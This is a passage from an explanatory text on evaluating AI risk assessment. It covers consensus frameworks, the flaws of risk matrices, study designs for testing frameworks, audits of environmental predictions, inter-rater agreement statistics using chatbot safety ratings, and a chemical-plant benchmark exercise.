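The most obvious advantage of consensus-based frameworks is their breadth. A small team can easily look only for the harms it already has in mind, and a framework built from many people's concerns points it to others. Ziosi and colleagues cite IEEE 7010, an engineering standard on well-being, which lists the people a self-driving car may affect. Besides drivers and pedestrians, it includes taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. NIST likewise notes that the people a system harms are not always the people who use it.

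Consensus also has a claim to legitimacy, because a public process with published drafts seems a better place to decide which harms count than one company's product meeting. But a company lawyer is more likely to attend a NIST workshop than the mother of a dependent teenager is, and governments can override what the participants agreed. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's note above the framework's text. Version 1.0 has a category on diversity and inclusion in the workforce, so the revised framework may look quite different.

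A shared vocabulary prevents some serious misunderstandings. Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains with safeguards in place. If a developer reports a "low risk" and means residual risk, a hospital that switches off one of the safeguards may think the risk is still low.

The case for consensus-based frameworks, like the case for expert panels, is strongest for harms that have no track record yet. Ziosi and colleagues accept that assessors may have to rely on expert judgement in such cases, but note that its limits for advanced AI remain underexplored. A framework at least ensures that someone asks about these harms and records an answer.

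### Open problems in risk management, and a reply

Ziosi and colleagues set out the criticism in most detail. They reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems, and sorted the problems by cause. Some problems arise because scientists do not agree on a method, some because AI does not fit established risk management, and others because organisations fail to do what everyone agrees they should.

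Most AI risk standards were written for systems with one job, and a team assessing such a system can list its intended uses and likely misuses. For a general-purpose model, that list is open-ended, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not go through possible misuses systematically. Responsibility is also hard to assign when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third builds it into a product.

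Developers rely heavily on tests of what a model can do to analyse risk. But risk also depends on who uses the model, for what, and with what safeguards, so a model that can write a convincing scam email may harm many people or almost none. Developers have little guidance on how to estimate harm from test scores. Limits based on capability work especially badly for discrimination and other rights violations, which may not show up in a model's performance at all.

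Comparing each model with the last one can also let risk build up gradually, which the paper likens to slowly boiling a frog. If a company accepts any new model that is at most 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases in a row could each be exactly 10% riskier and still pass. The risk would then be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original level.

Companies then have to judge the system as a whole, and the paper finds that they often don't state the rule they use. Some industries accept a higher risk in one area if risk falls by at least as much in another. Under that rule, a company could offset more emotional dependence on the chatbot with fewer data leaks, even though the teenagers who become dependent would benefit little from the change.

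Outside review does not reliably catch these problems. In many early audits described as external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

Defenders of consensus-based frameworks can fairly reply that much of the criticism concerns missing measurements, which a company would still lack if it abandoned its framework. NIST itself listed many of the same gaps in 2023. Ziosi and colleagues hope to bring AI practice closer to risk management rather than abandon it, and they point out that some problems are visible only because the field has made progress. Not all of the criticism applies to narrower systems. A hiring tool has one purpose, a known group of applicants and outcomes that an employer can count, so the older standards suit it fairly well.

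Other industries also show that agreement can produce standards stricter than advice. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and the regulator sets that limit for every manufacturer. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A common limit for AI would settle the disagreement between the company that tolerates 2% and the one that tolerates 1%.

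But it would not remove the disagreement between 0.05% and 3%. A shared limit is useful only if assessors can tell whether a system exceeds it. The review shows that many steps lack a tested method, but because it is a survey of the literature, it doesn't show how often assessments that follow a framework are wrong.

### How a risk matrix can mislead

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. The assessor puts each harm in a cell, which determines the harm's rating. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, one of the documents Ziosi and colleagues discuss, allows developers to report risk this way, for example as "unlikely" with "high" impact.

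Suppose an employer uses a hiring tool with two possible faults, either of which would cause it to reject qualified applicants. The employer scores each fault's likelihood over the coming year as 1 (below 10%), 2 (10% to 50%) or 3 (above 50%). It scores severity as 1 (fewer than 100 people wrongly rejected), 2 (100 to 1,000) or 3 (more than 1,000). It then multiplies the two scores to get the fault's rating.

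| | Misreads foreign degrees | Marks down career breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the fault | 55% | 45% |
| People rejected if it occurs | 110 | 900 |
| Likelihood score | 3 | 2 |
| Severity score | 2 | 2 |
| Matrix rating | 6 | 4 |
| Expected number rejected | 60.5 | 405 |

The expected number of people affected is the chance of harm multiplied by the number of people it would affect. By that measure, the fault with career breaks is almost seven times as bad, but the matrix ranks it second, so an employer who followed the matrix and had the money to fix only one fault would leave this one unfixed.

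The bands are so wide that the larger harm does not always get the higher rating. A harm that scores 2 on both scales can have an expected toll from 10 people (10% of 100) to 500 (50% of 1,000). One that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for severity can have a toll from just over 50 to 1,000, which overlaps with the first range. Replacing multiplication with another rule would not help here. The fault with foreign degrees is in a higher likelihood band than the other fault and the same severity band, so any sensible grid must rank it at least as high. The result also depends on where the bands are divided. If "likely" began at 40%, both faults would score 6.

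Narrower bands reduce the problem, and an assessor who has figures can multiply them. People use matrices because they often have no figures. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that the ratings then rest largely on intuition. Teams tend to be optimistic, to stick close to the first number anyone mentions, and to avoid high ratings that would delay a launch. The paper proposes using a list of 64 factors that an assessor can observe. The assessor asks whether anyone has tested for bias, whether this is a new kind of use, and how often similar incidents have occurred, rather than how likely a biased result is.

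Questions like these are easier to check than a guess about likelihood, and two assessors with the same documents may well give similar answers. But the factors still have to predict harm. For example, a team can measure the length of its documentation exactly and still learn very little about how many applicants the tool will wrongly reject.

### Studies that would show whether a framework works

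Murphy and Matthews also cite AI failures at companies that they say followed standard practices for assessing risk. At the property company Zillow, for example, a home-pricing system overvalued houses and led to losses of $304 million. A list of failures leaves out the harms that assessment prevented, so researchers need a comparison to find out whether a framework helps.

Researchers could start by giving the same cases to teams that use the framework and teams that don't. For example, they could recruit 40 teams and randomly assign 20 to use it. Every team would get the same number of hours and the same files describing ten real AI systems as they stood before launch. The researchers, who know what happened after launch, would count how many of the real harms each team predicted and how many it predicted that never occurred, and measure how close its estimates were. They could also record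 whether teams that use the framework agree with each other more than teams that don't.

The hours need to be equal because a framework's apparent benefit may come only from people spending longer on the task. The cases also need to be obscure enough that participants won't recognise them. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch welfare system that wrongly marked thousands of families as childcare-benefit fraudsters, a case many participants would recognise.

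Such an experiment tests predictions on paper, while phased introduction can test whether a framework reduces harm in a working organisation. A company with 12 product teams might draw lots to choose which three start using the framework each quarter. During the second quarter, researchers can compare the six teams that have started with the six still waiting. Anything that affects the whole company, such as a new model or a bad news story, affects both groups. Drawing lots guards against the most careful teams going first.

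The researchers should measure harm with a regular survey of users, identical for every team, rather than rely on the company's own incident reports. A team that has just adopted a framework will probably look harder for problems and report more of them, which would make the framework seem to cause harm. With only 12 teams, the study could detect a change in a common harm such as lost sleep, but would provide almost no evidence about a rare disaster.

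Where nobody can control who adopts a framework, researchers can compare adopters with other organisations. This is cheaper, but careful companies are more likely to adopt a voluntary framework, and their systems might have done less harm anyway. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing how much harm changed in each group after adoption, provided harm was following similar trends in both groups before. They also need to define "adopter", since one company may apply every category of NIST's framework and another only a handful. The EU's two start dates may allow another comparison, because some high-risk systems will come under the rules eight months before others. But lawmakers assigned the dates by type of system, so the groups will differ in more than timing.

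The remaining design is a later audit, in which researchers check the predictions in old assessments against what happened. Without a comparison group, an audit cannot show that the framework improved the predictions, but it does show how accurate they were. According to Ziosi and colleagues, IEC 31010, a standard on risk assessment techniques, already recommends comparing predicted with actual outcomes.

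NIST left the evaluation of its framework for later. Its roadmap lists measuring the framework's effectiveness and giving guidance on setting risk tolerances as priorities. NIST plans to work with experts in programme evaluation on measuring effectiveness. The framework also lists nine benefits that users can expect, such as clearer processes for deciding whether to release a system, better information sharing and a stronger culture of managing risk. All nine concern how an organisation works, so a study also needs to measure the accuracy of predictions or the amount of harm.

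Developers of assessment methods sometimes test them in other ways. Vei and colleagues rank types of AI harm by how their severity is distributed across reported incidents. The ranking stayed stable when they changed the number of incident labels or added errors to them, which is useful evidence of reliability. They also compared their measure with an older index from cybersecurity and treated a strong correlation as confirmation. But by their own account, each measure is a linear transformation of the other when applied to the same rankings, so the two would correlate perfectly on any data and the correlation doesn't confirm that the measure is valid.

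### Audits of environmental impact assessments

Environmental impact assessment has a longer record. Before an authority approves a quarry or a road, assessors predict its effects on the surroundings, and years later researchers can check those predictions against what happened.

Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) tried to check 865 predictions from the original assessments of 28 British projects that had received planning permission, using site visits, interviews and documents. They were able to audit 488 of the predictions (56%). Of those, they judged 383 (79%) accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate.

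The 79% is encouraging, but it applies only to the predictions that someone could check. The audit confirmed 44% of all 865 predictions as accurate or nearly so, which means the true figure could be anywhere between 44% and 88%, depending on how many of the unchecked predictions were right. The percentage also doesn't show how hard the predictions were. Where most possible impacts never happen, an assessor who always predicts "no impact" will score well.

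A stricter audit of a single quantity found predictions to be much less accurate. The Australian Conservation Foundation, an environmental campaign group, worked with university students to compare the direct greenhouse gas emissions that fossil fuel companies predicted when seeking approval with their projects' actual emissions. The predictions for two in three projects were wrong by more than 25%. The two audits are compatible, since "nearly accurate" may allow a wider margin and the British study covered many kinds of impact.

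Some of the Australian projects emitted less than predicted. The Australian Conservation Foundation found that most of these had closed or were running below capacity, and found none that had cut emissions with new technology. Auditors of AI predictions will face the same problem. If half as many teenagers sign up for the companion chatbot as the company expected, a forecast of how many will become dependent may be far too high even though the forecast rate of dependence was right. So the audit has to record the harm, how people used the system, and which version they had.

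EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, reports only a handful of studies on the accuracy of impact predictions, with mixed results. Assessors seldom missed an impact altogether, but they often overestimated or underestimated impacts. If AI frameworks follow the same pattern, they will be more reliable for identifying potential harms than for estimating their size.

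Promised benefits need checking too. Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) compared the predicted and actual economic benefits of coal mines in British Columbia in *Years late and millions short*. They note that officials often approve a project because its benefits seem to outweigh the damage, but rarely check afterwards whether the benefits arrived. A company that opens its chatbot to teenagers because it expects it to comfort lonely ones is making the same kind of prediction.

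Wood and colleagues could not audit 377 predictions, which is another reason for AI assessors to write a precise claim at the start. A later auditor cannot check a prediction of "medium risk".

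## Checking whether assessors agree

Assessors can reach different verdicts on even a precise claim, because they have to read the conversations, score the replies or judge how bad a predicted harm would be. The simplest check is to have two or more people assess the same material independently and compare their answers.

Suppose the company wants to know how often its companion chatbot encourages users to depend on it. Two raters, Priya and Dan, each read the same 200 conversations and mark every one as harmful or clear.

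| | Dan: harmful | Dan: clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya: harmful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Priya: clear | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

They gave the same answer for 180 of the 200 conversations, or 90%. That sounds good, but two people who rarely call anything harmful will agree most of the time even if they don't read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

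Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each rater used each label as often as before but assigned them at random. Priya and Dan each called 10% of the conversations harmful. By chance, both would call a conversation harmful 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would call it not harmful 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

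The low kappa points to a real problem, because Priya and Dan flagged 30 conversations between them but agreed on only 10. If the company employed only Priya, half the conversations she flagged would be ones Dan would have cleared. The kappa is also uncertain, since with 200 conversations its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.65.

Kappa also depends on how common the harm is. Suppose both raters had called 90 conversations harmful, both had cleared another 90, and each had flagged 10 that the other cleared. Raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80. A team that fills its sample with alarming conversations can therefore report a higher kappa than one that samples ordinary use, even if its raters are no better.

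### Choosing a statistic

Cohen's kappa suits two raters and unordered categories. It also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which here is 1 − 0.10/0.18.

Weighted kappa uses the same formula but counts large disagreements more heavily, so it suits two raters who use an ordered scale. If Priya and Dan had four categories from "harmless" to "severe", a common choice would be to count a difference of one step as 1, two steps as 4 and three steps as 9. The weights change the result, so the assessor should choose them before seeing the ratings.

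Krippendorff's alpha also divides observed disagreement by expected disagreement, but it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories, ordered scales or numbers. It would suit a project in which 12 people each read a different part of the sample. It estimates chance agreement by pooling all the ratings, regardless of who gave them.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. It extends the earlier formula for reliability by separating the raters' differences in strictness from the remaining error:

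ICC = Var(items) / (Var(items) + Var(raters) + Var(error))

An error that all the raters share still has no effect on the result, as with the bathroom scale. But if Dan scores everything a point lower than Priya, this version of the ICC, written ICC(2,1), goes down. Other versions ignore constant differences between raters and can give a much higher figure for the same scores, so an assessor has to state which version they used.

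### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Measurement Without Validity* attributed the low agreement among three psychiatrists to a vague definition of "safe". Their ratings came from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), which gives a fuller explanation. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each produced 90 replies.

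The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rating guide and practising on other replies. Each then scored all 360 replies alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them. One factor, "boundaries", measured how clearly a reply explained the AI's limits and advised professional help when the user needed it.

| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
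|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
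| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

For all factors combined, the ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. The rest came from the raters and error.

The scores for boundaries show the clearest pattern. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, C explained that a high score required the reply to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A only required a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, while B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and not try again. C put the most weight on the user's culture and circumstances, which the AI cannot know.

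This also explains the negative alpha. If you draw two scores at random from all the scores, both will sometimes be C's, and those will usually match because C nearly always gave a 2. Two scores for the same reply never both come from C, so they match less often than expected by chance.

Disagreement also varied by topic. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their average by 0.602 points for replies about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicide and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The six replies with the widest disagreement were all about suicide or self-harm, the topics Jafari and colleagues emphasise. It is worrying that experts disagree more where a mistake could be fatal, although the gap between suicide and ADHD is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

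The scores for the two harm factors, severity and likelihood, should be read more cautiously. The paper interprets C's high scores as a sign that C saw the most danger, but its scoring guide defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm. Unless C misread the scale, the assessor who was strictest about boundaries saw the least danger in the replies. Most harm scores were also near the top of the scale, and this lack of variation between replies lowers the ICC even when raters are fairly close. Severity and likelihood are supposed to be separate parts of risk, but their scores were so strongly correlated (0.914) that asking about both added little information.

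Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects differing clinical views, and that better measurement would not remove it. The evidence is strong for boundaries, because random error would not make C give a 2 almost every time. The conclusion is less secure for the other factors. The interviews came after the scoring, so the psychiatrists may have been rationalising their scores. Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once, so nobody knows how consistently they would have scored the same reply.

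A vague scoring guide may have contributed to the disagreement. A reply needed a "clear role statement" to score 4 on boundaries, but the guide didn't specify whether the reply had to mention that it came from an AI.

Other panels have shown low agreement too. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated chatbot replies for worrying behaviour, and the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.31.

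### Why some raters agree much more

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, reported far higher agreement, with an alpha of 0.799. Red teamers wrote 726 prompts to draw harmful replies from four models, and 17 trained annotators rated the 2,904 replies on a single five-point scale of harm.

The annotators' task was easier. The prompts asked for help with illegal acts, disinformation or unethical behaviour, so they could often see at once whether the model had refused or complied. The psychiatrists had to judge how good the help was in replies that nearly all tried to help. The annotators also gave one score per reply rather than eight, and the replies they rated ranged from flat refusals to seriously harmful content. That range raises alpha for the same reason that a higher base rate raised Priya and Dan's kappa. When Van Doren and Ford calculated alpha for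 each model separately, it was 0.818 for GPT-4o but only 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which often refused.

A follow-up, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), shows that a single coefficient can be misleading. Exact agreement was higher for Claude Sonnet 3.5 (64%) than for Pixtral 12B (46%), but alpha was lower for Claude (0.28) than for Pixtral (0.69). Annotators had marked Claude's replies "not at all harmful" 89% of the time, so much of their agreement could be expected by chance, which alpha discounts. The researchers also calculated Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings, and got 0.96 for Claude and 0.77 for Pixtral.

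Both coefficients are useful. The AC2 is high because the annotators often recognised harmless replies as roughly harmless, but the low alpha means they may not reliably pick out the few harmful ones. An assessor looking for a rare harm needs to know the alpha, and should publish the full table of ratings so that readers can calculate either coefficient. The earlier paper's alpha of 0.534 for the same model is another reason for assessors to state exactly how they calculated a coefficient.

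Assessors can agree closely even when the subject is suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. They trained the clinicians, gave them a form with 30 defined items, and checked for drift after every 30 conversations. Agreement between the clinicians, measured by alpha, was 0.77.

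The form gave clinicians a set answer to the kind of question the psychiatrists had disagreed about. It classes a chatbot's failure to remind the user that it is an AI as "suboptimal" with low potential for harm, so a clinician with C's views would still have to tick that box. The high alpha shows that clinicians can apply a shared rule consistently, but not that the rule is right. All six also worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the evaluation, and may have shared its outlook. Even so, 229 of the 1,350 pairs of ratings differed, and the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

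Raters agreed least when they had nothing to observe. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that helps people imagine what could go wrong with an AI application they are building. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the paper's authors, rated the 989 harms that participants listed. Three raters scored each harm's likelihood and severity on a four-point scale. The average weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. One participant suggested that a wrong summary of an article might damage a journalist's reputation, and the three raters scored its likelihood 1, 4 and 3.

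The researchers suggest that raters drew on different backgrounds and knowledge. A rater who has worked in a newsroom can picture an editor's reaction, while another has to guess. The disagreement matters for risk matrices because they rely on ratings of likelihood and severity. It also weakens one of the study's own results. The tool helped people list more harms, and Wang and colleagues found no significant change in the harms' rated likelihood or severity, but ratings this unreliable could easily hide a change.

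All these raters at least judged the same material, whereas whole assessment teams that choose their own tests have more ways to differ.

### What to do when agreement is low

When raters disagree, an assessor should first find out what kind of disagreement it is. Comparing the raters' average scores shows whether one is stricter than the rest. Having each rater score some of the same conversations again a few weeks later shows how often they contradict themselves. Both checks require a record of who gave each rating. Pandita and Welty (2026) note in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that standard evaluations often lack this record and typically collect only three to five ratings per item.

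Priya and Dan should then go through the 20 conversations they disagreed on together. In one, a girl writes at midnight that she would rather talk to the chatbot than to her friends, and it replies that it will always be there for her. Priya calls this encouraging dependence, and Dan calls it comforting a lonely person. If the guide covers only replies that discourage users from seeing other people, Priya has read it too broadly. If the guide doesn't cover the case, the assessor can add a rule, with this conversation as an example.

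The raters then need to try the new guide on conversations they haven't discussed, because they may remember what they agreed about the old ones. If they understand the guide but apply it carelessly, more training and practice should help.

A clearer guide may not be enough to make assessors agree. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) revised their guide to teenagers' safety with chatbots over 11 rounds with clinicians. Ten clinicians then rated 30 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one, to check an AI model that would rate the rest. Most of the remaining disagreement was about whether a criterion applied at all, such as whether a teenager's remark counted as a sign of suicide risk. Asking separately whether a criterion applies and whether the reply meets it reveals this kind of disagreement.

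At least two of the three clinicians chose the same category in 612 of 658 cases (93%), but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. With four categories, three people picking at random would produce such a majority 62.5% of the time, and majorities would be even more common if most criteria obviously didn't apply.

Making the criteria more precise can also go too far. Raters will agree almost perfectly on whether a reply contains a helpline number, but a chatbot can give the number and still talk a teenager out of calling it. Jafari and colleagues warn that long training sessions may only teach experts to conform. This concern is fair if the trainer pushes everyone towards one clinical view, but much less so if the training clarifies what a word in the guide means.

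### Averaging and differences of principle

Averaging scores from more raters reduces random error. One rater might miss a sarcastic remark and another might make a mistake because they are tired. These mistakes are unrelated, so they tend to cancel. If each rater's random error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 for the average of four raters and 0.25 for the average of 16.

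The ICC for an average of k raters is:

ICC(2,k) = k × ICC(2,1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(2,1))

Averaging the psychiatrists' ratings raises the overall ICC from 0.269 for one rater to 0.525 for three. Nine similar raters would reach about 0.77, but ratings of boundaries alone would need 32 raters to reach 0.75. A high ICC for the average means only that another panel of the same kinds of psychiatrist would produce similar averages.

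When A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3. The rating guide defines a 3 as a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still a little too directive, and neither psychiatrist thinks that describes the reply. Adding more raters would not bring the average closer to a correct answer. If two thirds of a large panel rated like A and the rest like C, the average would be near 3.3; with the proportions reversed, it would be near 2.7. Whoever recruits the panel would therefore be deciding how much an AI has to disclose, possibly without realising it.

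It is better to separate the fact from the principle. Raters can record whether each reply says that it comes from an AI, and they should agree almost every time. The assessor can then report how many replies pass by C's standard and how many by A's, as with the rival definitions of dependence. Jafari and colleagues similarly recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start and keeping their ratings separate. They also suggest sending the most disputed replies for further human review, which seems sensible for replies about suicide, where a wrong answer could do great harm.

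A decision-maker can still use results that report disagreement. In Priya and Dan's ratings, 5% of conversations count as harmful if both have to flag a conversation, and 15% if one is enough. A company that tolerates at most 3% has to change the chatbot either way. If its limit is 10%, whether it has to change the chatbot depends on the 20 disputed conversations, so it should settle what counts as harmful before deciding.

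### Three raters and fixed cut-offs

Three raters are enough to reveal a serious disagreement, but too few to show how common each view is in their profession. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States, and one of them, C, accounts for most of the gap on boundaries. Without C, the largest difference between the raters' averages on that factor would have been 0.28 points instead of 1.69. Having the same three people score another thousand replies would not solve this. An assessor with a fixed budget has to choose between scoring more conversations, to learn more about the chatbot, and adding raters, to learn how much the result depends on who does the scoring.

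Researchers often compare their coefficients with fixed cut-offs. Jafari and colleagues rate an ICC below 0.40 as poor, 0.40 to 0.59 as fair, 0.60 to 0.74 as good and anything higher as excellent. On this ICC scale, the reliability of the same scores is poor for a single rater (0.269) but fair for the average of three (0.525). For alpha, Jafari and colleagues consider values below 0.67 too unreliable to support conclusions, while Bentley and colleagues use a threshold of 0.70. These cut-offs are conventions that don't adjust for how common the harm is or what the ratings are for.

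How much agreement is enough depends on the decision. A company comparing two versions of the chatbot over thousands of conversations can tolerate a lot of random error, because most of it cancels out. It needs much better agreement if a single rating determines whether someone contacts a teenager's parents. The company can test this directly by making the decision again with each rater's scores alone. If the app would open to teenagers on Dan's ratings but stay closed on Priya's, they don't agree well enough for this decision, even if their kappa is 0.80.

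## Having independent teams assess the same system

Someone else chose the 200 conversations that Priya and Dan both read, decided which harm to look for and wrote the rating guide. Another team assessing the same chatbot might have interviewed users instead, or assumed that teenagers would use it twice as much as adults. A full assessment involves dozens of choices about scenarios, data, models and assumptions. Even if two raters agree on every conversation, their agreement doesn't show whether another team would have made the same choices.

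To find out how much assessors' choices affect the results, researchers can have several teams assess the same case independently and compare their findings. Safety engineers call this a benchmark exercise, although it has little in common with the benchmarks used to score AI models. The chemical industry provides a detailed example.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

From 1998 to 2001, seven teams analysed the risks of the same ammonia store in an EU-funded project called ASSURANCE. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the results. The teams came from six European countries and included a regulator, a consultancy, a university and several research institutes. The store supplied a fertiliser plant, and its main tank could hold 15,000 tonnes of ammonia at −33°C. A large leak could send a toxic cloud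 towards nearby homes.

All seven teams received the same documents and the answers to everyone's questions, and the project arranged one site visit. Each team then listed what could go wrong. The lists differed greatly in detail, but all of them included the most important accidents. The teams also analysed a common set of accidents so that the coordinators could compare their numbers.

Five teams estimated how often one 10-inch pipe would rupture. The lowest estimate was 2.0×10⁻⁸ a year (once in 50 million years) and the highest was 4.0×10⁻⁴ a year (once in 2,500 years), a difference of a factor of 20,000. The table shows two of the assumptions behind each estimate. The last column gives the teams' later estimates, made after the coordinators told them all to assume the same pipe length and hours of use.

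| Team | Length of pipe | Time in use | First estimate (per year) | Later estimate (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 m | 20 hours a year | 2.0×10⁻⁸ | 9.0×10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | 900 m | 24 hours, once in 100 years | 3.9×10⁻⁸ | 1.0×10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 800 m | Always | 7.0×10⁻⁵ | 8.0×10⁻⁷ |
| 7 | 900 m | Always | 1.7×10⁻⁴ | 1.8×10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10 m | 8,000 hours a year | 4.0×10⁻⁴ | 4.6×10⁻⁶ |

Team 5's first estimate was 3,500 times Team 4's. Team 5 counted eight times as much pipe and assumed that it was always in use rather than in use for 20 hours a year, a factor of 438. Together, these assumptions give a factor of 3,504, which explains nearly the whole gap, and neither concerns how pipes fail. Team 3 counted the least pipe but got the highest estimate because it added the chance that something would hit the pipe from outside. In other cases, teams took different failure rates from the same data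 source.

The six teams that estimated frequencies agreed much better on which accidents were unlikely. All of them ranked a burst truck tank as the least or second least likely accident, even though their estimates of its frequency differed by a factor of about 150. They agreed less on the most likely accident, which four of the six thought was a failure of the arm that unloads ships.

The seventh team counted how many independent things had to go wrong before each accident could happen. Its conclusions were very different from the other teams'. It rated an accident involving the truck's tank among the most likely and one involving the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, though it agreed with several of the others that the main tank was unlikely to rupture. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that counting safeguards ignores how good each one is. Four independent safeguards that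 each fail half the time will all fail about 6% of the time, more often than a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

The teams also meant different things by "likely" and "catastrophic". For a catastrophic rupture of the main tank, some assumed that all the ammonia would escape at once. Others assumed that the steel tank would break but the concrete wall around it would hold, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would rupture. Two teams could call the accident "catastrophic but unlikely" and have different accidents in mind. AI assessors who use such words in a risk matrix can easily misunderstand each other in the same way.

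Some of the disagreement came from gaps in knowledge. When ammonia spills onto water, some dissolves and some evaporates, and the teams' figures for the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%.

Differences like these can change decisions. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, one team calculated that the gas could kill people up to 570 metres away, and another calculated 3,800 metres. A planner who hired the first team might allow houses a kilometre from the tank, where the second team calculated that people could die.

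The planner could not rely on the first team's margin of error to show how much other teams' results might differ. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between teams' results.

### Shared assumptions and prescribed methods

Once the teams used the same assumptions, the spread for the 10-inch pipe fell from a factor of 20,000 to about 6. For six of the other ten accidents, the highest estimate was less than 100 times the lowest, though the gap had grown for two of those six.

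For the arm that unloads trucks, the estimates still differed by a factor of 14,000. Team 3 had divided this accident into four possible causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a joint is defective, or someone connects the arm badly. Published failure data covered only the first cause, so the team had to guess how likely the other three were, and those guesses largely determined its result. Without Team 3, the estimates would have differed by a factor of 40. But Team 3 was not necessarily wrong, since the other teams may have overlooked ways for the arm to fail.

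For the truck's tank, the spread grew from about 150 to 3,100 because Team 5 raised its estimate more than 600-fold. The accident moved from least likely to fourth most likely on that team's list, so the agreement on ranking was less reliable than it first appeared.

Participants in a Dutch exercise from the same period were asked to follow the "coloured books", the Dutch guidelines for risk analysis. The exercise, reported in *Benchmark risk analysis models* (Ale, Golbach and colleagues, 2002), compared five combinations of methods and software on an imaginary plant that handled flammable and toxic substances. The results were largely within a factor of ten of one another.

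They were this close even though every participant departed from the books somewhere. Participants did so because the software required it, a rule was impractical, or they disagreed with a rule in principle. Differences were small for accidents that the books covered and larger where methods were less established.

The two exercises are not directly comparable, because they used different plants and one measured the spread in overall results while the other measured the spread for one pipe. But both suggest that shared methods and assumptions make results more consistent. This helps a regulator compare two plants, because a difference in their results is then more likely to reflect the plants than the analysts.

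Consistent results can still be wrong. Once they had the same assumptions, three ASSURANCE teams gave exactly the same estimate for another pipe, 9.0×10⁻⁷ ruptures a year. All three had used a general failure rate of about one rupture a year for every 10 million metres of pipe. With 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, the calculation is:

10 × (8,000 / 8,760) × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁷

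If pipes at this plant fail ten times as often as the general rate, all three estimates are ten times too low, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

### Three ways to check a risk analysis

One of three ways to check a risk analysis is parallel analysis, in which another team repeats the work. The other two are a reality check, which compares the analysis with what happens, and peer review, in which outside experts look for mistakes in the analysis.

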